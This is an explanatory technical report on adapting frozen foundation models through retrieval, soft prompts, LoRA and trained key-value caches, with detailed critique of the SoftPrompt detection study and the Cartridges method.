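# External memorisation: adapting frozen foundation models through embeddings, prompts and retrieval

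## What it means to adapt a model without changing its weights

A foundation model is a large neural network that a laboratory trains once, at great expense, on a broad mass of text, images or other data, and that people then use for many tasks. What it learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Users may need the model to handle material its training did not cover, such as one hospital's records or the faults in one factory's castings. One option is fine-tuning, which changes the weights through more training on the new data. Another is to freeze the model, leaving its weights unchanged, and store the new knowledge elsewhere for the model to read at run time. One name for this second approach is external memorisation.

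"External memorisation" has no fixed meaning in the research literature, and "memorisation" on its own usually refers to training details that end up in a model's weights. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, found no widely adopted definition even of "memorisation". One definition they favour measures how much more likely a network is to get an example right if that example was in its training data than if it was left out. Measuring this for the weights takes a second training run, whereas with a store of text outside the model, one entry can be deleted and the question asked again.

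### How a transformer reads

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table gives each token an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it. In the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, each embedding has 12,288 numbers. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and uses those scores to choose the next token.

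Attention matters most here. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and returns a weighted sum of their values, in which the best matches count most. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, gives the usual way to compute the weights. The layer takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results), divides it by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and applies the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one.

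Suppose the query is (2, 0, 2, 0) and there are three tokens to look at. The keys have length 4, so the divisor is 2.

| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (5, 5) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The output is the weighted sum of the values, about (7.9, 2.1), which is mostly A. Now suppose we add a fourth row that doesn't come from any token in the text, with key (2, 0, 2, 0) and value (0, 10). Its score is 4, so it gets 83% of the weight, and the output changes to about (1.3, 8.7). The weight matrices and the query are unchanged. Much of external memorisation consists of finding extra rows that change the output in a useful way.

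A model that generates text one token at a time stores the keys and values of earlier tokens at each layer in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) class the cache as working memory by default. It becomes long-term memory only when someone saves it and loads it again in a later session.

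### Fine-tuning, LoRA and the reasons to avoid them

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts all of them, step by step, to make the correct answers in the new data more probable. This produces a complete second model, which must be stored separately. One copy of GPT-3 takes 350 GB, so a hundred versions for a hundred tasks take about 35 TB (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*).

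LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a layer's weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B. For an input x, the layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so if W₀ is a square matrix of side 12,288, A and B together have about 98,000 entries, compared with about 151 million in W₀. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. For GPT-3, each task adds only a 35 MB file, and a hundred tasks take up 354 GB, including the base model. Quality did not drop on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, where a RoBERTa model with 0.3 million LoRA parameters averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million.

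The objection that each task needs its own copy of the model applies to full fine-tuning but hardly at all to LoRA. Other objections to changing the weights are stronger. Training on something new can damage the model's earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, because nothing in the new data rewards keeping them. Repeated updates are also slow and costly, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) gives this as the reason why most agents built on language models run with fixed weights. Removing an outdated fact from the weights is also still a research problem, whereas deleting it from a document store is trivial.

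Users also often have no access to the weights, because the companies behind the strongest models keep them private. Some of these companies sell fine-tuning as a service for some of their models, but the customer still depends on what the company chooses to offer. LoRA doesn't solve this, because adding BAx to a layer's output requires access to the layer.

### A fixed function and what surrounds it

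Write the model as a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights. Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ + Δθ. External memorisation leaves θ alone and changes only what the function receives or what happens to its result:

y = C( f([m, x]; θ), s )

Here m is stored knowledge that goes in alongside the input, s is a second opinion from some other source, and C is the rule for combining the two. Most systems use either m or s. The knowledge can sit in several places:

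- In text. Someone writes or looks up the relevant words and puts them in the prompt.
- In input vectors. The system places extra vectors among the token embeddings, and these need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts, a handful of vectors found by training, are of this kind. *Memorilla* (2026) describes a system that puts a row of memory vectors, each the same length as a token embedding, in front of the question, and ordinary attention does the rest.
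- In a KV cache. The stored items are keys and values for every layer, like the fourth row above.
- In a datastore: a large table of past examples, each filed under a vector, which the system searches for the nearest matches to the current input.
- In a separate module. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) attaches a small trained network that takes one of the frozen model's internal vectors, near the end of the last layer, and produces its own scores for the whole vocabulary beside the model's.

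Text, input vectors and cache are successive stages of one process, because the model turns text into embeddings and embeddings into keys and values. Storing knowledge at a later stage saves the model work at run time and lets training shape the knowledge more freely. It also requires more access and ties the knowledge to one model, because that model's internal values don't work in another. Anyone who can type a prompt can supply text, but supplying a cache requires access to every layer. When the weights are left alone because the model is closed, text is therefore usually the better choice. A separate module can sometimes still be used, however. VentureBeat reported in 2026 on MeMo, a separate memory model that works with both closed and open models.

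### Text retrieval, the simplest case

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) requires no training of the language model and no access to its internals. An engineer splits a collection of documents into passages, runs each through an embedding model, which gives passages on similar subjects similar vectors, and stores the vectors in a database. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it to a vector, and software finds the closest stored vectors and puts the matching passages in the prompt ahead of the question. For example, when an employee asks about parental leave, the frozen model receives the relevant page of the staff handbook along with the question. If the policy changes, the company updates the page and leaves the model unchanged.

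The answer depends heavily on the search. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model may well answer from it. Short passages can lose the context that explains them, while long ones use up room in the prompt and include irrelevant text.

The techniques behind external memorisation are older than the term. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) credits neural attention to Bahdanau and colleagues in 2014, and the transformer followed in 2017. RAG dates from 2020, when Lewis and colleagues searched Wikipedia passages with a neural retriever. Prefix tuning and prompt tuning, which train vectors for a frozen model to use, appeared in 2021, as did LoRA. The LoRA paper reported that prefix tuning was hard to optimise, that extra trainable parameters did not reliably improve it, and that the prefix took up space the task could have used. In 2022, Memorizing Transformers saved keys and values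 from earlier text and searched them for near matches. Since 2025, much of the work has gone into training the memory, whereas RAG only stores and searches it.

### Hard cases

LoRA is hard to classify. Hu and colleagues say that they freeze the pretrained weights, which is true of W₀, and an adapter can be a separate file that a server loads for one customer and drops for the next, so the method looks external. But BAx enters in the middle of the computation, at each adapted layer, and Hu and colleagues point out that BA can be added into W₀ and the result run as an ordinary model. That model is f(x; θ′), with new weights and nothing outside them. A passage of text or a saved cache cannot be merged into the weights in this way. This report therefore counts LoRA as fine-tuning that is easy to undo.

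A loaded cache also affects every layer, and it can disturb answers to questions unrelated to its contents, but it works differently from an adapter. In the worked example, the fourth row outweighed A, B and C without changing their scores of 2, 0 and 1. An adapter on the query matrix would change the query itself, and therefore its match against every key, for every token the model reads while the adapter is on.

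Some systems complicate this by giving each document its own adapter. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) describes such work, including a case in which a second network generates the adapter on the fly from the document's embedding. That system stores an embedding, but the model runs with altered matrices, so the reasoning about LoRA still applies, though not perfectly.

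A small second model is easier to classify, even though it stores knowledge in weights. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a small transformer to imitate a retriever, so that it learns what the retriever would have looked up, and leaves the original model's parameters, θ, unchanged. This counts as external memorisation because the definition requires only that the knowledge be stored outside θ, whether or not storing it involved training.

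The meaning of "frozen" also varies between papers. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (2026) adds to each block of the model an attention layer that reads a stored memory and is scaled by a coefficient that starts at zero. It takes "frozen" to mean that the original weights are not updated, while the inner layers stay open to intervention. That seems a fair use, and the stored memory does remain outside θ, but the method requires access to the model's code and weights. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) goes further and writes facts from a conversation into a feed-forward layer by direct calculation, without gradient training. By the definition above, that model is not frozen, because its weights change.

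### Where the surveys draw the line

Surveys classify the same mechanisms in other ways. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three classes: token-level memory, which people can read and edit; parametric memory, held in weights; and latent memory, held in internal vectors. Han and colleagues put nearly everything numerical in a single parametric class.

| Mechanism | Han and colleagues | Hu, Liu and colleagues | External memorisation? |
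|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable text | nonparametric | token-level | yes |
| Learned input vectors | parametric | latent | yes |
| Saved KV cache | parametric | latent | yes |
| Small second model | parametric | external parametric | yes |
| LoRA adapter | parametric, with a condition | external parametric | no |

Han and colleagues count LoRA adapters as memory only if somebody specifies how to write, combine, retrieve and roll them back. They class a LoRA trained once and left alone as adaptation. They are equally strict about text, and exclude one-off retrieval unless the system also manages what it keeps, updates and deletes. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies memory as explicit if it has its own read and write interface, as a nearest-neighbour datastore does, and as implicit if it only follows the model's computation, as the KV cache does.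 It excludes RAG pipelines altogether, as engineering around the model. By contrast, *Parametric Memory Decoding for Zero-Shot Routing in LoRA-Based External Parametric Memory* (2026) takes for granted that a bank of LoRA adapters is external memory.

These schemes mostly classify by different criteria (whether a person can read the store, who controls it, whether it survives the session), so they can all be reasonable at once. For comparing costs and failures with those of fine-tuning, the useful criterion is whether θ changed.

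A more basic objection is that none of this should be called learning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) compares an external store to a novice with a textbook, who can look up what someone wrote down, while an expert who has absorbed the principles can handle a situation they have never seen. The paper concedes that a frozen model may still work out a new case from a rule in the retrieved text. The objection applies most to stores of past cases and much less to a trained module, which computes an output for any input. It is right that, with all of these methods, the model loses the ability when the store or module is removed. If someone deletes the handbook page, the model no longer knows the leave policy, which is a defect if the policy is still in force and a convenience if it is not.

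## A few learned input vectors: soft prompts for object detection

Soft prompts are one of the most compact ways to store task knowledge outside the weights. In 2021, two research groups tried them on language models and disagreed about where the trained vectors need to go.

### Prefix tuning and prompt tuning

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adapts GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to turn small tables into sentences, such as a restaurant's name, price and location into a one-line description. Written instructions failed on GPT-2, so Li and Liang trained vectors instead. They put ten extra positions in front of the input and gave each its own key and value at every layer, which adds rows to every attention table in the model, filled in by gradient descent. The prefix had 250,000 numbers, compared with the model's 345 million weights. On the restaurant data it scored 69.7 on BLEU,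 a measure of word overlap with human-written text, compared with 68.2 for full fine-tuning. With only 50 to 500 training examples, the prefix beat fine-tuning on this kind of task by an average of 2.9 BLEU. On summarising news articles, for which there were far more examples, fine-tuning did slightly better.

They also tried a simpler version that trained only the input embeddings and left the frozen layers to compute everything above them. BLEU fell to 62.2, and they concluded that input vectors alone were not expressive enough.

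Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) tested this simpler version in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, using T5, a family of Google language models, and SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-understanding tasks. The trained vectors performed worse than fine-tuning in the small T5 models, but the gap shrank as models grew, and at 11 billion parameters the vectors matched fine-tuning. Five vectors of 4,096 numbers each make 20,480 trained numbers per task, and the largest model did well even with a single vector.

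A soft prompt needs a frozen model that already responds to what comes before the question. Google had pretrained T5 only to fill in gaps in text, and several mid-sized versions never learned to produce a permitted answer on many of the tasks, whatever vectors were placed before the question. Lester and colleagues had to train T5 further, once, on ordinary text continuation before prompt tuning worked reliably at every size.

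Freezing the weights also seemed to help on unfamiliar material. After training on questions about Wikipedia articles, the soft prompt scored 66.8 on questions from school textbooks, while the fine-tuned model scored 54.3. However, fine-tuning scored higher on two of the six unfamiliar datasets.

### Detecting objects from ten labelled images

In September 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple applied prompt tuning to images in a method called SoftPrompt. They used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that reads images and text, for object detection. Given an image and a list of classes, the model has to draw a box around every instance and label it. Their benchmark, Roboflow20-VL, has 20 domains, most of them unlike ordinary web photographs, such as aerial views of airports, faults in industrial parts and dental X-rays. Each domain has ten labelled training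 images.

The input has the form [image; soft tokens; text]. The model's image encoder turns the picture into a long row of embeddings, one for each small patch. After these come one to three trained vectors, the soft tokens, and then the text query with the class names. The model replies with box coordinates written out as text, so the researchers could train with the same loss that language models use for predicting the next token:

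L(S) = − Σₜ log p( yₜ | image, S, text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ ; θ )

Here S stands for the soft tokens, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the correct answer, and θ for the frozen weights. The loss is small when the model gives each correct token a high probability. Each training step calculates how a small change in S would alter the loss, tracing the effect back through every frozen layer, and then adjusts only S.

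Every soft token starts as the embedding of a space character. An extra space hardly changes what a prompt means, so training begins from roughly the frozen model's original behaviour.

The researchers chose the number of soft tokens separately for each domain. Ten domains got one token, five got two and five got three, an average of 1.75. Each token has 4,096 numbers, so the average prompt has 7,168 trained numbers and takes up about 30 KB on disk.

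They measured success by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with a true box, meaning the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, reaches a set threshold. If a true box is 10 units by 10 and a prediction of the same size is shifted 2 units to the side, they share 80 units of area and cover 120, so the overlap is 0.67. For each class, software ranks the predictions by confidence and computes an average precision, which is high if the model finds most of the objects without many false alarms. mAP is the average of these scores over all classes and ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The shifted box passes at 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 and fails at the other six, so tighter boxes raise mAP.

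| Method | Trained numbers | mAP, 20 domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, class names only | 0 | 10.8 |
| Frozen model, with written instructions | 0 | 11.3 |
| GEPA (automatic search for a text prompt) | 0 | 11.6 |
| DetPO (automatic search for a text prompt) | 0 | 12.5 |
| SoftPrompt | 7,168 on average | 14.2 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 14.2 |
| Grounding DINO, a specialist detector, fine-tuned | 172 million | 35.7 |

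### How solid is the tie with LoRA?

The LoRA figure is the best from six ranks tested between 4 and 128, and the other five scored from 12.1 to 13.7. A tie with 24,000 times fewer trained numbers is striking, but several things complicate it.

LoRA and the soft prompt tied on average, but they are not interchangeable, because each led by a wide margin in some domains. LoRA led on aerial images, by 20.2 to 9.0, and on documents, by 19.9 to 14.6. The soft prompt led on sports, by 13.8 to 9.6, and on a mixed category of other domains, by 14.3 to 9.4.

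Adding written instructions for each class to the query also raised the best LoRA score to 14.8. The researchers have not yet trained a soft prompt with those instructions, so we don't know whether it would match LoRA. It is also unclear how much they trained LoRA, because two appendices give different recipes. One gives 30 passes over the data in batches of 32, and the other gives 70 steps in batches of 2. The appendix with 70 steps cites the saved training files as evidence. If it is right, each adapter saw only about 140 examples, and a longer run might have done better or might have overfitted.

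Results also depend on the random seed, which fixes things like the order of the training examples. Retraining nine of the domains with two more seeds gave a standard deviation across seeds that averaged 28% of the score, though the paper elsewhere describes the spread as 20–28%. On lacrosse images, the first seed scored 24.1 and the other two scored 11.0 and 13.2, both below the 14.2 of the frozen model with no soft prompt. Rescoring the same trained prompt changed the result very little, so the noise comes from training. LoRA's spread was smaller on six of the eight domains where the scores were high enough to compare, by factors of 2 to 37.

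Two of the nine domains are poor evidence, because every run scored about zero on dental X-rays and the researchers scored wb-prova, a plant-and-animal set, at inconsistent image resolutions. Over the other seven, the frozen model averages 7.5. The soft prompt averages 11.9 with the first seed, which produced the study's main results, and 9.2 and 8.9 with the other two. Averaged over all three seeds, the soft prompt scores 10.0 and LoRA scores 10.1. The two methods are still level, but the soft prompt's gain over the frozen model falls from 4.4 points to about 2.5.

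### Where the tokens go, and what they start as

Each token attends only to earlier ones, so the model computes the same internal vectors for soft tokens at the front whatever the image shows. Soft tokens between the image and the text can gather information from every patch, and the text can then attend to them. The researchers give this as the reason for the order [image; soft tokens; text], and they tested all six possible orders of the three parts.

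The abstract reports 10.0 mAP for the chosen order and 8.4 for other placements. In the detailed results, from single runs on nine domains, the chosen order scores 12.4 and the other five score between 6.9 and 9.6, with an average of 8.4. The 10.0 is close to the chosen order's average over three seeds on those domains. If that is its source, the abstract compares an average over seeds with single runs, which makes the gap hard to interpret, though the chosen order beat the frozen model on every domain where any order worked. Placing the text first and the image last gave better results on aerial images (11.4 against 8.0), where the query names only one class. In their 2021 work on tables, Li and Liang found a small difference the other way, with trained vectors scoring 69.7 in front of the input and 67.9 just after it. The best position seems to depend on the task.

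Starting from a space also goes against earlier results. Lester and colleagues got their best scores in smaller models by starting from the names of the possible answers, and Li and Liang did slightly better with words related to the task than with unrelated words such as "elephant". For detection, starting from class names gave 9.0 mAP on the nine domains, starting from the word "detect" gave 9.6, and starting from a space gave 12.4. The researchers' explanation is that a meaningful word disturbs a working prompt, and training then has to undo the disturbance. Loss on held-out data was a poor guide to detection quality. Starting from the average of all the vocabulary's embeddings gave the lowest held-out loss in every domain, yet scored only 7.5 mAP, below the frozen model's 8.9.

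The prompt's length also has to be chosen carefully. On wb-prova, an eight-token prompt scored 5.9, while the frozen model scored 27.6. The researchers recommend trying several lengths for each new domain, always including zero. They also repeated the procedure on Gemma-4-12B, an unrelated Google model, training on some of the ten images and using the rest to choose settings. The chosen settings beat the frozen model by an average of 11.0 mAP across eight domains on the held-back images, but by only 0.8 on the test images, where three domains got worse. It seems that ten images, though enough to train a soft prompt, are not always enough to tell whether it is good.

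### The claim of no forgetting

The study's most attractive claim is that soft prompts cause no catastrophic forgetting. To test this, the researchers ran the detection-adapted models on NaturalBench, a set of questions about photographs that has nothing to do with detection. The questions come in groups, and a model earns credit only if it gets a whole group right. The unadapted model scored 37.1. The rank-64 LoRA adapter, which had tied with SoftPrompt on detection, lowered the score by 35%, to about 24, and the rank-128 adapter lowered it by 56%, to about 16. The study reports no loss for the soft prompt.

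They did not measure that zero with the soft tokens in place. They explain that a user would not supply a detection prompt when asking a general question, so the frozen model gets the same input as before and must give the same answers. This is correct, and they openly describe it as a guarantee by construction, but it means they compared a model with its adapter active to one without its soft prompt.

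An adapter can also be switched off. Hu and colleagues pointed out that subtracting BA recovers the original weights, after which an engineer can add a different adapter. If the adapter is kept separate, no subtraction is needed. According to *LoRA Adapters*, a manual page for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, each request can specify an adapter, and the server handles it in parallel with requests to the base model. A factory could send its defect photographs through the adapter and everything else to the base model, and LoRA would then have a loss of zero on NaturalBench for the same reason that SoftPrompt does. Forgetting still occurs when an operator merges the adapter into the only copy of the weights or leaves it on for all traffic.

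The remaining difference is convenience. After training, the researchers add the soft tokens to the model's vocabulary as new named entries. An ordinary server can then run them without modification, and a request activates a domain by including its tokens. The rank-64 adapter is a 666 MB file that the server must apply inside every adapted layer. With thousands of customers, the difference in storage and serving could be large, but it doesn't affect what the model remembers.

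A fair test of forgetting would run the old task with the new vectors still loaded. Nobody has done this for SoftPrompt, but there is older evidence from image classifiers. *Fine-tuning Image Transformers using Learnable Memory* (Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues, 2022) added a few trained vectors at each layer of a vision transformer to teach it a new classification task. With the vectors left in place, accuracy on the old task commonly dropped by 20–40%. The paper fixed this with an attention mask that stopped the image patches and the old task's output token from attending to the new vectors, so the old computation ran exactly as before. The new task got its own output token, which could attend to everything. The size of the drop may not carry over to SoftPrompt, which has at most three vectors, all at the input. But SoftPrompt's vectors would probably also reduce accuracy on old tasks,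 because anything that shifts the output usefully on one task can shift it harmfully on another.

LoRA's losses also depend on the adapter's size. A rank-4 adapter trained on a single domain lowered the model's score on RefCOCO, a test of finding the object that a phrase describes, by a negligible 0.01 points on average. However, rank-4 LoRA scored 12.1 on detection across the 20 domains, two points below the soft prompt.

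### Moving a prompt to another model, or into words

A soft prompt is an input, so an engineer can try it on another model whose embeddings have the same length. The researchers loaded the prompts they had trained on Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged, into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, and the average score rose from 9.9 to 10.7. Scores rose on 13 of the 20 domains, by 2.9 on average, and fell on the other 7, by 3.1 on average. A fair coin gives 13 or more heads in 20 tosses about one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the prompts transfer anything between models.

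The prompts' starting score, on their original model, was also inflated, because the researchers used the test images to pick the better of two token positions for each domain. This raised the score from 14.2 to 14.7, and they disclose it. Their main comparison with LoRA doesn't have this problem, since they fixed the position in advance. In a second comparison, the same transfer scored 11.6 instead of 10.7, and the researchers don't explain the difference.

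They also tried to turn the soft prompts into text. With the soft tokens loaded, they asked the model to describe the objects in each image before detecting anything, then had it summarise the descriptions into an ordinary text prompt. That prompt, used without soft tokens, scored 12.5, level with DetPO. The same procedure scored 12.2 when the model wrote the descriptions without soft tokens, so nearly all of the benefit came from asking it to describe the objects. The soft tokens improved the result on ten domains and worsened it on ten. On Qwen3.5-9B the text prompt scored 9.3, below the 9.9 the model scored with class names alone.

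A toy experiment shows more clearly what the vectors hold. The researchers trained ten soft tokens on a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to make it add up a short list of numbers without an instruction. It got 100 out of 100 held-out sums of two-digit numbers right. When they asked the model what the tokens meant, with no numbers nearby, it produced fragments of Hebrew and Greek. The vocabulary entry closest to every token was a rare musical symbol. But when they put the tokens before 53 and 93, as in training, and asked what the task was, the model replied that it was to find the sum, so the vectors worked as an instruction only in the setting where they were trained.

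### A robot policy

The researchers tested the idea outside detection on π0.5, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence. In π0.5, a vision-language model reads camera images and the instruction, and a second network, the action expert, computes the robot's movements. The researchers gave π0.5 ten demonstrations of each of three tasks in a simulated kitchen, then ran 60 trials per method.

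| Success rate | Trained numbers | Item from counter to cabinet | Turn on tap | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30.0% |
| Soft tokens in both parts | 49,152 | 23.3% | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| Same, training stopped early | 49,152 | not run | not run | 45.0% |
| LoRA, vision-language part | 19.6 million | 23.3% | 21.7% | 66.7% |
| LoRA, both parts | 26.5 million | 26.7% | 26.7% | 78.3% |

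The first attempt followed the detection recipe and put eight soft tokens into the vision-language part only. It succeeded in 1.7% of trials on the cabinet task, and neither more tokens nor longer training reliably helped. The training loss depends only on the movements that the action expert produces, so tokens in the vision-language part could affect it only indirectly, when the action expert attended to them. After 16 tokens were added to the action expert's own input, the soft prompt performed as well as the smaller LoRA.

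The frozen policy could already open the drawer 30% of the time. Fully trained soft tokens lowered that to 21.7%, a drop of five trials in 60 that could easily be chance. The researchers describe the drop as an override, in which the tokens change the input in the same way at every moment and so replace a skill the policy already had with a rigid copy of ten demonstrations. Stopping the training early raised success to 45%, but they picked the stopping point by trying several on one of the three seeds. LoRA, which changes the weights, reached 66.7 or 78.3%, and its lead over 45% is much too large to be chance.

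### Does the model already know?

The researchers conclude that modern vision-language models already have much of what specialised domains need, and that the difficulty lies in learning how to prompt them. In one sense this has to be true wherever a soft prompt works, because the weights haven't changed and the model could always have done the same thing given the right input. In the toy experiment, for example, the model can already add, and the soft prompt only has to indicate that addition is the task. The conclusion also fits some detection results. On pages of academic papers, where the model has to box parts of the layout such as titles and tables, two soft tokens raised the score from 4.4 to 15.9, and two vectors are unlikely to hold a description of what each part looks like.

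On the two medical domains, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.0 or less with text prompts, soft prompts and LoRA. The researchers conclude that the model lacks the necessary knowledge and that ten examples cannot supply it, whatever the method. Their results count against the second conclusion, because fine-tuning on the same ten-image sets raised the score of Grounding DINO, a specialist detector, from 0.4 to 35.3 on the same medical images.

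LoRA may have failed there because the researchers adapted only the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B and not its image encoder. If the encoder discards the details that distinguish one shadow on an X-ray from another, soft tokens and adapters later in the model can't recover them. A LoRA on the image encoder would test this, but the researchers didn't train one. Whether or not this explanation is right, their practical advice holds. They recommend a specialist detector or a heavier form of training if scores in a domain stay at zero after a few short training runs with soft prompts.

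## A trained key-value cache for a document: Cartridges

SoftPrompt used at most three trained vectors per domain, which can be enough to indicate a task but leaves little room for facts. To answer a doctor's questions about a patient, the model needs the contents of that patient's record. Putting the whole record in the prompt works well, and the frozen model has to read it only once if it keeps the resulting KV cache for later questions, but the cache of a long document takes up a lot of memory.

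### How large a KV cache gets

A transformer stores a key and a value for each token at every layer. It also splits attention into several heads, which run the operation side by side on shorter vectors. The size of the cache is therefore:

bytes per token = layers × KV heads × numbers per head × 2 × bytes per number

In a model with 32 layers and 8 KV heads of 128 numbers each, the cache stores a key and a value for each token in every head of every layer. With 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, each token needs 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, the figure that *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025) gives for Meta's Llama 3 8B. A document of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a large company's annual report, then needs about 12 GiB. The model's 8 billion weights take about 15 GiB at the same precision.

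The formula does not include the number of weights, so a small model can have a large cache. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times and stores separate keys and values for each pass. This takes 1.5 MiB per token according to *kv cache calculations*, twelve times as much as the 8B model needs.

Published cache sizes are sometimes wrong by a factor of two. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford study that introduced the method described below, gives 84 GB for a 128,000-token context on the 70-billion-weight Llama. *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from the storage company MinIO, gives 40 GiB for that model. The formula also gives 40 GiB. Storing the cache in 32-bit numbers would take 84 GB.

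A large cache mainly limits how many people one chip can serve. An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, has 80 GB of memory. The 8B model's weights take 16 GB and each 128,000-token cache takes about 17 GB, so only three users fit. With 1,024 tokens each, more than 400 would fit. In a blog post on the same work, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and Arora (2025) put the chip's peak output at about 10,000 tokens per second with the short contexts and about 130 with the long ones.

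### Training a shorter cache

Eyuboglu and colleagues replace the document's long cache with a short one trained by gradient descent, which they call a cartridge. It has the same form as Li and Liang's prefix, but it holds the contents of a document rather than a task.

The first method in Cartridges trained the short cache to predict the document's own text, token by token. The cache memorised a financial report almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, and the model could then complete any passage from the report. The model could do little else, and did badly on questions that required reasoning or combining facts. Training had repeated the same text many times and rewarded only reproducing it.

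The method that worked, which they call self-study, has three steps:

1. Choose a length p, from 128 to 8,192 tokens in their tests. Run the frozen model on the first p tokens of the document, and use the resulting keys and values as the starting cache.
2. Cut the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens. Give the frozen model a chunk and a general instruction, such as to ask a question about it or request a summary. Then give a second copy of the same model the chunk and the question, and have it write the answer. Repeat this many thousands of times.
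3. Run the frozen model on each of these exchanges twice, once with the chunk in its prompt and once with only the short cache. Adjust the cache so that the second run's predictions move towards the first run's.

The third step is context distillation. The model with the chunk is the teacher, and the same model with the cache is the student. If Z is the cache, c the chunk and x₁, x₂, … the tokens of the exchange, training looks for the Z that minimises

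Σ KL( p( · | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ; θ ) ‖ p( · | Z, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁ ; θ ) )

summed over every token position i in every exchange. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q it is Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the two are identical.

Suppose a record shows that a patient had surgery in March. Where the answer names the month, the teacher gives "March" a probability of 0.7, "April" 0.2 and "May" 0.1. With an untrained cache, the student might give them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a divergence of 0.60. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence falls to 0.02. The ordinary next-token loss would use only the token "March" in the answer, whereas distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities for the other months, so each exchange provides more information for training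 the cache.

The teacher needs only one chunk in its prompt at a time, so the document can be longer than the model's context window (the most text it can take in at once). At run time, an ordinary server loads the cache as if it had just processed a p-token prompt.

### What the short cache can do

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method on three long-document tasks with small Llama models. LongHealth has multiple-choice questions about fictional patient records, QASPER has questions about research papers, and MTOB asks the model to translate from Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book. On average, the models did as well with the short caches as with the full text, using 38.6 times less memory, which allowed 26.4 times the peak throughput. The memory saving was about 100 times on research papers and about 10 times on patient records.

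A trained 0.96 GB cache scored 55.1% on LongHealth, slightly better than the document's full cache, which was 13.8 times larger. A trained 52 MB cache scored 47.7%. DuoAttention, which shrinks the original cache without training a new one, scored 43.0% with 6.77 GB.

For the translation task, the researchers trained a cache for an 8B model on the whole grammar book, which is 484,000 tokens long and exceeds the model's 128,000-token window. The 0.54 GB cache scored 36.1 on chrF, which measures how much a translation's short character sequences overlap with those of a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama 4 Scout, which has 13 times as many weights, scored 36.3 with the book in its prompt. However, the benchmark's creators had also cut the book by hand to 60,000 tokens, and the small model did about as well with that version in its prompt as with the cache. A good part of the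 saving on this task therefore came from leaving out pages that don't help with translation.

Several details of the recipe turned out to matter a lot:

| Choice | Task | Plainer version | Chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the document's first tokens, instead of random vectors | LongHealth (accuracy) | 29.9 | 55.3 |
| Distillation, instead of next-token loss on the same exchanges | MTOB (chrF) | 24.9 | 33.5 |
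| Five kinds of instruction for writing questions, instead of one | MTOB (chrF) | 24.1 | 32.0 |
| The same | LongHealth (accuracy) | 43.6 | 48.4 |

Training needs to start from real keys and values, but they hardly need to be relevant to the document. A cache initialised with the keys and values of random tokens scored 51.3 on LongHealth, only four points below one initialised with the document. To explain this, Diaz (2025) proposes in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES* that the keys stay stable during training and can even be reused for other documents, while most of the compressed content ends up in the values. If so, real tokens supply keys that the frozen model's queries already match well, and training mostly has to change the values the model retrieves.

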